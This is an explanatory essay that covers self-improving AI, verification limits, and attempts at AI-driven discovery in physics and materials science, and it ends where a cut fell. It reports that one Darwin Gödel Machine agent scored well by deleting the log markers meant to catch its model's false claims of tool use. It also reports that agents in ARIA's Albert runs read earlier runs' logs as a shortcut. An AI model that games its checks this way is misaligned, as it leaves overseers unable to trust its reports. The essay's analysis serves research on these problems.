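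The proof replaces a trial of the new code, but it doesn't replace observation of the world. The machine can add its inputs to a proof as new theorems, and it can do the same with the output of a program it has run. It might even prove that it should rewrite itself to carry out experiments, if it can expect the information to be worth the resources they use.

One reason nobody has built a useful Gödel machine is that its initial search for proofs is too slow. The search tries short programs that write proofs, giving each a share of the time. Schmidhuber shows that this takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best such program would need, but if that program has 50 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, the constant is around 10⁵⁰. This obstacle matters less than it did in 2003, since AI systems now find proofs that no blind search could reach.

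The harder problem is that nobody knows how to write axioms from which one could prove that a change to a modern AI system is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, which may help one language model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained.

Some real improvements also have no proof at all, so the machine never makes them. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much in such cases either. This is true of people who insist on a proof, but most engineers will accept a change that keeps doing well in tests.

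### Trusting a successor

A program also faces an obstacle when it evaluates a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose the program acts only on what it can prove from a set of axioms, T, and the successor would use the same axioms but reason faster. The program can't work out in advance everything the successor will prove, or it would not need the successor. It therefore needs a general guarantee that if the successor proves an action to be good, the action is good.

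Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules this guarantee out. According to the theorem, for any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P itself. Let P be the statement 0 = 1. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this about itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, counts this limit among the obstacles to self-improvement, because a program would need that guarantee to verify that its modified versions keep its original goal.

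The program could still verify a successor with weaker axioms. If its axioms are T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, it can verify a successor that uses only T. But that successor can only verify one with still weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

This seems to affect even simple rewrites. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. The machine could prove that the faster code gives the same output. But to prove that finding proofs sooner is useful, it apparently has to assume that the changes it proves to be good are in fact good, and it cannot justify that assumption.

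Löb's theorem limits what the program can prove about its successor, but does not make the successor unreliable. People work around the same limit by assuming something without proof. For instance, the proof that Lean's con-leche kernel is reliable assumes that set theory is consistent. Testing a successor also avoids the problem, because a test result does not depend on whether the successor's axioms are sound.

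### Replacing proof with tests

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version of Schmidhuber's idea was feasible until there were agents built on powerful language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of these, starts with a coding agent made up of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite the Python code but not the model. Each round goes as follows.

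1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set, and the most promising agents go on to a larger set still.
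5. Any agent that works and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, with tests that show whether a fix works. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model. The table compares the original agent with the best ones they found.

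| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The evolved agents made improvements a programmer might make, such as replacing a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. The transfer results suggest these changes are useful in general. Some of the measured gain was probably luck, though, because picking the highest scorer among many agents favours lucky ones. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used to select it, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark.

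Passing these tests proves that an agent solves more programming tasks, but not directly that it is better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that rewriting one's own code is a programming task too. To test this, they had the original agent make all the changes. Progress levelled off sooner, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses the question by considering how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

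Zhang and colleagues also had the system work on a fault in its language model, which sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not. A program scored the agents by looking for special markers in their logs. Some agents reduced the fault, but one earned a high score by removing the markers, so the program could no longer detect the fault. Although the check was independent of the agent's opinion, the agent could edit the markers it relied on.

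Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, tested MetaRSI, a system that improves a language model by changing its training data, its weights and the software around it. MetaRSI had no access to the final tests. After one round, they ran the next round twice from the same starting point and with the same budget, once with the original improvement procedure and once with a version that MetaRSI had revised. The original added 4.9 points on average over four benchmarks, and the revised version added 7.2. This is recursive improvement in Wen's sense, because the system got better at producing later gains. But the gains shrank quickly, and by the fifth round the original procedure was adding only 0.7 points and the revised one 1.4.

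### Why no gate is perfect

A better check would have caught the agent that removed the markers. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether any automatic check could be free of such weaknesses. They define a "gate" as a procedure that always either accepts or rejects a proposed update. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if the proposals can be any programs, including ones that refer to the gate.

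The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be the current program, with a score of 0, and suppose that there is a perfect gate V. Someone could then write a program q that works like this:

1. Run V on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If V accepts, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that q can refer to its own code in this way. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and V has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and V has rejected a real improvement, so V is not perfect in either case.

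A different gate could handle q by running it, but the same recipe would produce another program that defeats the new gate. Making the gate random does not help, because if it was wrong at most a third of the time, a computer could try every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the more probable verdict, which would give a perfect gate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

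A gate can avoid every mistaken change by rejecting everything, or catch every improvement by accepting everything, but no gate can do both. The Gödel machine's gate is a more useful compromise because it accepts only changes it can prove are improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

They also show that a gate can meet both requirements under these restrictions:

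- each test has a time limit, and a program that runs out of time fails;
- the gate considers a limited number of proposals;
- generating each proposal also has a time limit.

The gate can then try every proposal. The trick with q stops working because q would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the time limit. If the score depends on interaction with an environment, the gate also needs finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, a limit on computation at each step, and probabilities and rewards that a computer can calculate exactly. An exact simulator, like the one for Go, can satisfy these conditions, but most real environments don't have one.

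The guarantee applies only to the score under the time limit. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one task and breaks it on another. After five updates it scores 5, and every update has passed the gate, but the program can now solve only five of the ten tasks, even given enough time. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

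The theorem concerns what programs do, so connecting the AI to a laboratory would not produce a perfect automatic gate. Moser and colleagues point out that their theorem does not cover gates that consult a person, but this does not show that such a gate would be perfect.

### Where self-improvement loops exist

Real projects manage with imperfect checks, and Tan and colleagues surveyed the domains where they do. The survey found 45 systems that improve themselves in a loop. Some systems work in more than one domain, so it counted 55 loops across 22 domains. The researchers then ranked the domains on a five-step scale according to how people check practical work in each.

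| Step | Usual check | Example | Domains | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running tests or comparing with a known answer | Software engineering | 9 | 41 |
| 2 | Simulation | Engineering design | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | Repeating machine-learning research | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | An experiment with an instrument | Materials science | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Expert judgement | History | 6 | 1 |

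Fifty-three of the 55 loops are in domains on the first three steps. Domains further down the table tend to have fewer loops (the rank correlation between step and number of loops is −0.75). Tan and colleagues conclude that verification, more than ability, determines where self-improvement can happen.

The ladder measures how easily a computer can carry out a check, not how good the evidence is. A measurement of a real material is on step 4, below a simulation, but is usually better evidence about the material. The ladder also ranks domains, and individual loops can differ from their domain. One of the software systems relies on a grading rubric instead of tests, and the only loop in law sorts criminal charges into categories, a narrow task with checkable answers. In a separate count, 14 of the 45 systems had no answer key or test suite. Ten of those 14 used rewards from games or simulated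 environments, which the ladder puts on step 2.

The way Tan and colleagues chose cases for the survey may strengthen the correlation. They counted only systems that reported a numerical result on a named benchmark, which would have excluded a project that historians judged informally. They also added four domains because new systems had already built loops there, and all four are on the first two steps. These additions did not create the pattern, since the correlation was −0.79 in the original 18 domains.

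To separate the effect of verification from that of ability, they compared 17 domains that had ability scores. After they controlled for ability, the correlation between step and number of loops was still −0.67. After they controlled for step, the correlation between ability and number of loops was 0.45, which was not statistically significant. With only 17 domains, that is weak evidence that ability doesn't matter. The scores are also hard to compare, because the one for software engineering comes from Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, and the one for history comes from GPT-4o, which is two years older. Such errors make an effect of ability harder to detect.

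Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation, which is that the people who build these systems are mostly programmers and work on what they know. A more direct test would be to create a reliable automatic check for part of a field that lacks one and see whether anyone then builds a loop there.

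## General relativity: how much theory can come from little data

An AI can test new code by running it, but it must test a theory of gravity against observations. Without a laboratory, it would have to rely on the observations it already had, so its progress would depend heavily on how much theory it could derive from limited data. Yudkowsky made the boldest estimate in 2008, writing that a superintelligence watching a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

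### Three frames of a falling apple

The claim comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one per second, in what looks like a binary message to Earth. The average IQ in this world is 140, and nearly all of its best minds work on the problem. After a month and a half, 4,194,304 bits have arrived, and the stars stop changing for ten years. By then two theories are left: the bits are either a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a system like the Game of Life. The second message fits small movements of the objects but none of the leading automata. The third shows how those movements change, which forces a major revision of the physics. From the fifth on, the messages look almost exactly as people expect.

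In the story, humanity stands for a fast-thinking AI, and the slow aliens who sent the message stand for people. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently.

There is a reason for the number three. One frame shows where the apple is, two show how fast it is moving, and three show whether its speed is changing. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls 5.4 millimetres before the second frame and another 16.3 before the third. The difference of 10.9 millimetres, divided by the square of the time between frames, gives an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second per second. (A mind that did not know the frame rate or the size of the apple would get the answer only in pixels and frames.)

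Yudkowsky says that general relativity would by then be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. He does not say that the mind would know it to be true. He also accepts that data limit what anyone can infer. A single bit, for example, cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But he argues that these limits lie far beyond anything people have achieved.

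Even the people in the story depend on observations. They reject the automata because of the second message, and much later they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did. To build something, they get an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials.

### What a webcam cannot show

In a long rebuttal, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the mind would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. But titotal argues that inventing the equations would be no achievement, since a monkey at a typewriter could do it. Titotal's test is whether the frames give the mind knowledge it can use.

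According to the rebuttal, the first images are very informative, but later ones soon add little. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the mind could work out that it is a solid three-dimensional object. Once the mind knows that the apple accelerates steadily, however, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Counting bits is also misleading, because a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains hardly any useful information.

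Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, but titotal points out that falling apples look like evidence against it, because two apples dropped side by side do not visibly approach each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is even smaller because of an arithmetical slip, which does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed equipment built for the purpose, with lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

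The apple's fall also has simpler explanations than Newton's. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might naturally accelerate. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the mind has to suppose that something off-screen is about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. Even then, it could not tell how the force depends on distance, because the Earth's pull changes by about three parts in ten million over a one-metre drop, too little for any webcam to detect.

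Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. For an apple falling in a room, their predictions differ by about one part in a billion. A bent blade of grass would not help much, because its shape depends on its weight, its stiffness and the structure of its cells, none of which the mind knows.

At the end, titotal reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics made without either theory of gravity. So a world can look like this without obeying general relativity. A mind that might be in a simulation would also have to consider that the simulation's makers may have used the simplest rule that worked, such as a constant downward acceleration.

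### How simple is general relativity?

Some of these arguments are weaker than others. Anyone who thinks about a picture will suppose that the world continues outside the frame, so a large unseen mass is not absurd. An inverse-square law is also a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point covers an area that grows with the square of the distance. Besides motion, a real photograph contains clues about light, such as shadows and the refraction in a drop of water, and light was Einstein's route to relativity. But a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, far too few to reconstruct a spectrum.

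People dispute whether Newton's law is simpler than Einstein's equations. It looks much simpler and is certainly easier to program, but a law that takes longer to simulate doesn't necessarily take longer to state. For a mind that already knows the geometry of curved spaces, Einstein's law for empty space is only a few symbols long. But that geometry also has to be stated, and the theory is a natural choice mainly for someone who already accepts special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and light. Einstein had strong evidence for special relativity from electricity and light, which the mind at the webcam lacks because it has seen only an apple.

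Bayes's theorem shows how much the apple could contribute. It gives

odds of Einstein against Newton after the frames = odds before × P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton).

Both theories make practically the same prediction for the apple, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. If the mind thought general relativity a thousand times less likely than Newton's theory before it saw the apple, it still does afterwards. Yudkowsky may be right that a superintelligence would have general relativity on its list, but it would have found the theory mostly by doing mathematics, and it could not verify it from three frames of an apple, or even three million.

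### Mercury and the eclipse

According to titotal, the laws of physics came from centuries of specialised experiments, and an AI could interpret those experiments much faster than people did but would still need them. General relativity fits this account only partly, because Einstein ran no experiments for the theory. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind recounts the history in *LLMs can't jump* (2026).

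Einstein started from a conflict between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, in which nothing can travel faster than light. In 1907 he realised that a person falling off a roof would not feel gravity, and that someone in a box accelerating through empty space would feel as if they were standing on Earth. Both are true only if all objects fall at the same rate, which experimenters had by then confirmed to about one part in a billion. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they mistakenly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. They published a different set, which Einstein took two years to abandon.

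Old observations of Mercury then provided a check. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun moves by about 5,600 arcseconds a century as seen from Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The slow wobble of the Earth's axis explains about 5,025 of these and the pull of the other planets about 532, which leaves 43. (titotal's figure of 38 is the estimate that the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier published in 1859.) Many astronomers suspected that an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, caused the remainder. This was reasonable, since Le Verrier had helped to find Neptune in the same way, but nobody found Vulcan.

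In general relativity, the extra turn per orbit is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43. All the numbers in the formula came from earlier measurements, and Einstein could not adjust any of them to improve the fit. He announced the result on 18 November 1915, a week before he presented the final equations. The same record counted against his 1913 equations, which gave only about 18 arcseconds.

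General relativity implies that the Sun bends passing starlight by up to 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much as a calculation based on Newton's theory. Nobody had measured this bending before the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers photographed stars close to the Sun and compared their positions with those on photographs taken at night. British expeditions got 1.98 arcseconds in Brazil and 1.61 on the island of Príncipe. A second telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but the astronomers discounted it because its images were out of focus. Radio telescopes have since confirmed Einstein's figure far more precisely.

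In 1911, Einstein predicted a deflection of starlight about half his later figure of 1.75 arcseconds. A German expedition set out to test this at an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War stopped it. Good photographs would have shown that he was wrong. He corrected the mistake himself by working out a better theory, but it took a measurement to decide between the two predictions.

The tests of general relativity using Mercury's orbit and the eclipse relied on observation, without any experimental intervention. Einstein's starting points came from earlier experiments on falling bodies and the speed of light. An AI with the scientific record of 1915 could have checked the theory against Mercury's orbit without new data, but the eclipse test required photographs that had not yet been taken.

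### Evidence that everyone already had

Philosophers disagree about how much the Mercury result should count. In 1980 Clark Glymour described what they now call the problem of old evidence. Let T be the theory and E the evidence. By Bayes's theorem,

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E).

Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before general relativity, so the probability of this evidence, P(E), was already 1. If the theory T implies E, then P(E | T) is also 1. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of T by P(E | T)/P(E), which is 1 here, so the evidence does not raise the probability of the theory. Yet Einstein and most physicists since have regarded Mercury's orbit as some of the best early support for general relativity.

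One answer, which Daniel Garber developed in 1983, is that Einstein learned in November 1915 that T implies E, although he already knew E. Finding this out took a long calculation, and learning it can raise the probability of T, so this is another case in which deduction is informative. A second answer is to ask how probable E would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. If that person gave the right figure for Mercury a 1% chance, a theory that implies it would become up to a hundred times more probable once they learned the figure.

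Some philosophers also give new predictions more weight because a theorist can tailor a theory to known facts. General relativity has no adjustable number that Einstein could have fitted to Mercury's orbit, but he went through several drafts and knew which answer he wanted. Suppose each wrong theory has a 2% chance of matching Mercury's orbit by luck. Someone who tries four wrong theories has about an 8% chance of at least one match, which is still fairly small, but a program that tries a million will find about 20,000 matches.

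Automated research makes this worry much more serious, because an AI can generate candidate theories so easily. One remedy is to hide part of the record until the theory is finished. In *That Alien Message*, students who have never looked at the data see the first 32 rows of a message, invent a theory and then predict the other 224. A data centre could treat an archive of measurements in the same way. This is harder to do with a language model, which has usually read much of what people wrote about the archive before anyone asks it for a theory.

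### Models that stop at an old date

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes the proposal and several attempts at similar tests in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

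The choice of date matters. Einstein published the link between gravity and acceleration, which he called the happiest thought of his life, in 1907, and his first full calculation of the bending of starlight in 1911. A model trained on these papers would not need to discover that link, but it would still need to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein until 1915.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, set a harder test with GPT-1900. The model has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text written before 1900. Hla then trained it further on old physics books. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how he next used rewards to train it to reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave the model Einstein's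 thought experiment about an accelerating lift.

According to Zhang Jiaxin, GPT-1900 mostly failed. It produced plausible physical language but seemed to be imitating old texts without understanding how the phenomena were connected. Its best answer was on the photoelectric effect, where it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but also to Newton's view that light consists of particles, which the model could have read about. Einstein's decisive step was to propose that a quantum's energy is proportional to the light's frequency, because experimenters could test that.

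A success would have been hard to interpret anyway. The standard 22-billion-token model "includes some post-1900 data", according to Hla's description of a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Hla therefore trained the stricter version from a separate base and filtered its physics texts for anachronisms. Later training can also give away answers if whoever assigns the rewards knows modern physics, because the rewards can push the model towards it, much as a model trained on filtered data gradually absorbs the verifier's knowledge.

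The larger model talkie-1930 is unsuitable for Hassabis's test because its training texts run to the end of 1930, 15 years after general relativity. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Turing's theoretical computer of 1936 or the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942. So far the results are modest. After seeing a few examples of Python, a programming language created decades after their cutoff, models of this kind can write some very short programs. In one case, talkie was given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the inverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

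Talkie has also learned about things that its training data should not cover, including Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced how such facts got into their own model, TypewriterLM, whose 1913 cutoff falls between Einstein's 1911 and 1915 work on gravity. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a text from before 1913. As a result, TypewriterLM learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

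Luo and colleagues asked several of these models about historical events. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some accurate information beyond the question. For events before each model's cutoff, talkie got 34.5% right, TypewriterLM 6.2% and GPT-1900 5.6%. For later events, no model got more than about 0.1% right, or 0.9% when the year did not have to be correct. That is not much leakage, but a single paragraph about curved space in the training data could be enough to spoil a test of general relativity.

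The low scores on earlier events are a bigger problem. A model that scores so poorly on nineteenth-century events is unlikely to transform that century's physics, so its failure shows very little about what a strong model could do. Training stronger models takes more old text, which is scarce and full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. More text also raises the risk that modern facts slip in unnoticed.

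### Where the premises come from

Zahavy thinks language models would fail Hassabis's test for a deeper reason: general relativity needed abduction, the kind of reasoning that proposes a new explanation for something surprising. In his view, they are good at induction, which finds a general rule in many examples, and are quickly mastering deduction, which works out what follows from a rule.

Zahavy argues that induction doesn't explain general relativity, because Einstein had almost no data to generalise from. Newton's theory fitted nearly everything, and people could explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. A program that looked for the shortest description of the data would have had little reason to rebuild physics on curved space, and might have just added the planet. Zahavy argues that deduction doesn't explain the theory either, because it needs premises,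 and Einstein had to find those first. He accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and might even have caught Einstein's 1913 error.

Zahavy argues that Einstein found his premises by imagining what it would feel like to fall or to stand in an accelerating box. Zahavy calls this kind of reasoning manipulative abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* contrasts it with ordinary abduction, such as when a doctor picks the disease that best explains the symptoms. Zahavy grants that language models can do ordinary abduction, but he thinks an AI needs a world model for the manipulative kind. A world model is a simulation in which the AI could, for example, cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

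Some evidence supports him. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but did not find the law of gravity. Instead it arrived at a different, incorrect law for each system. But this result concerns one kind of model, and the model failed at induction from plentiful data, which Zahavy counts among AI's strengths.

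His argument that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap rests mainly on one discovery by one person. Einstein may have thought in sensations, but this does not show nobody could reach the same premises through words and equations. Physicists had already published the fact that all objects fall alike, and Ernst Mach had published his criticism of Newton's ideas about motion. Mathematics also provides some evidence against him. In May 2026, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions. He added that the AI had still combined ideas from the existing literature, whereas Einstein had leapt from seemingly unrelated material.

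Kelly grants that a machine could have brilliant ideas but doubts that it could find out which are true, while Zahavy doubts that a language model could have the ideas. A world model might help it come up with them, but could not replace observations of Mercury. If the world model's designers built it on Newton's physics, a simulated planet would follow a Newtonian orbit however often the AI observed it.

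### Experiments in invented worlds

One way to avoid leakage from old texts is to make up laws that nobody has written about. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, did this with an AI scientist called Albert. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, each with around five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. Since the laws are new, ARIA can test current models instead of weak ones trained on old books.

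Albert consists of several copies of a language model with different jobs. Each world has three to six instruments, which an Explorer tries out. A Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses which one to test, and a Technician runs the experiment. A Chronicler condenses the records when they get too long. The cycle repeats until the Director judges the theory complete or 24 hours have passed.

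GPT-5.5 discovered all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash discovered two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. The ecology, genetics and physics worlds were harder. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of them, and some rules were found by none of the models ARIA tried. But scores had risen a lot over the previous six months.

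This is good evidence that language models can do more than repeat variations on what they have read. Albert could not have looked up the rules, and the virtual instruments could show that its guesses were wrong. In some early runs the agents took a shortcut by reading the logs of previous attempts. ARIA then isolated the runs from each other.

The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model with a 30% chance of solving a world completely in one attempt would do so at least once in three attempts 66% of the time. Wrong rules were not penalized, so a submission with five true laws and ten false ones would get full marks. Language models judged which rules a submission had found, although people checked many of the results. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot tell how strange the rules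 are. ARIA also worries that if AI models helped to create the worlds, the puzzles may suit AI models.

Albert ran its experiments on computers, and the laws it found are facts about programs that ARIA's staff had written. ARIA could mark the answers because it had the list of rules, which nobody has for nature. The worlds were also fully observable, so Albert already had instruments for everything it needed to measure, whereas a physicist may have to build them first.

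## New materials predicted by computer

Predictions about real crystals are harder to check than the laws Albert found in its virtual worlds. In November 2023, *Nature* published two papers that many people took as proof that AI could discover materials on a huge scale. One reported computer predictions of hundreds of thousands of stable crystals. The other described a robotic laboratory that had made dozens of predicted compounds in 17 days.

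### How GNoME predicted crystals

*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that GNoME, an AI tool from Google DeepMind, had found 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) explains the method. GNoME generated more than a billion candidates, mainly by taking known crystals and swapping some of their elements for others. A neural network estimated the energy of each candidate and discarded the unpromising ones. For the rest, a slower program calculated the energy using density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum equations for a crystal's electrons. The results became training data for the next version of the network. In the first round, DFT confirmed less than 6% of the structures that the network predicted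 would be stable, but after six rounds it confirmed more than 80%.

"Stable" here means that a crystal's atoms could not reach a lower energy by separating into other crystals. For example, suppose the energies of two pure elements, A and B, are set to zero, and the known compound AB has an energy of −1,000 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. The four atoms in a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A, for an average of −500 meV per atom. A₃B is therefore stable only if its energy is below −500 meV per atom. Chemists call the boundary formed by the lowest available energies the convex hull.

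A crystal predicted to be stable may no longer count as stable when someone proposes a new competing crystal. Suppose A₃B counts as stable with an energy of −520 meV per atom. If someone then proposes A₂B at −720 meV per atom, the atoms of A₃B could form A₂B and leave one atom of A over, for a lower average of −540 meV per atom, so A₃B is no longer stable. This is why GNoME has two totals. All 2.2 million structures were stable compared with the crystals in earlier databases, but only about 381,000 were still stable when they were also compared with each other.

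GNoME's check was a computer experiment. Passing it proves that a crystal has a lower calculated energy than its listed competitors at absolute zero, but not that anyone can make the crystal or that the calculation is right. Only DFT was used to check the network's predictions during training, so the network got better at predicting DFT results, including the mistaken ones. Merchant and colleagues did repeat some calculations with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable, but this compares one simulation with another.

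Laboratory results also support some of GNoME's predictions. GNoME started with data from March 2021, and chemists continued to make crystals independently after that. Of the structures they reported, 736 matched GNoME's predictions. These matches are good evidence that the method can find real crystals. But they include only crystals that somebody managed to make, so we can't tell from them how many of the other 380,000 could be made.

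### Novelty, credibility and usefulness

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, looked for predictions that were novel, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. They picked ten entries at random from the list of materials predicted to be stable. For every one, they found a known crystal with essentially the same structure, usually made of similar elements. Merchant and colleagues, by contrast, had counted more than 45,500 new structural types. If a quarter of the list had entirely new structures, a sample this small would still miss them all about 6% of the time.

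But that count may be inflated, because many of the predictions put atoms in an order that real crystals probably lack. One predicted compound, TbSmSeO₂, gives terbium and samarium separate positions. Their ions have the same charge and almost the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly share the same positions at random. The crystal would then belong to a familiar family of compounds. DFT does not capture this disorder because it simulates a small repeating block of atoms at absolute zero.

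At higher temperatures, disorder has an advantage. A crystal settles into the state with the lowest free energy, E − TS, where E is its energy, T its temperature and S its entropy, a measure of how many arrangements of the atoms are possible. If two elements mix at random in equal numbers, each shared position lowers the free energy by

kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this comes to about 76 meV. In TbSmSeO₂, two of every five atoms occupy shared positions, so the average is about 30 meV per atom. The network's typical error in predicting DFT energies was only 11 meV, so this omission matters more than the error that training reduced.

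Some entries were hard to believe for other reasons. TbSmF₃₀ has 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, and its predicted structure is full of fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride contains. More than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements. One of these is actinium, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it.

Cheetham and Seshadri considered the overall compositions credible and expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, although they had not found any. They objected to calling the entries materials, a word they reserve for compounds that have shown some use. DeepMind stood by "all claims" in its paper, according to Silicon Republic.

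### The A-Lab and its X-ray patterns

The other *Nature* paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), seemed to supply the missing experiments. It reported that the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The A-Lab is a laboratory loop in which robots weigh, mix and heat powders, and software decides what to try next. The researchers chose targets that DFT placed on the convex hull or within 10 meV of it, using data from DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database.

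To find out what it had made, the A-Lab shone X-rays at each powder. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ that satisfy

nλ = 2d sin θ,

where n is a whole number. A crystal therefore produces a characteristic row of peaks. Their positions depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. Most powders contain several crystals, whose peaks overlap. Szymanski and colleagues had software interpret the patterns as follows.

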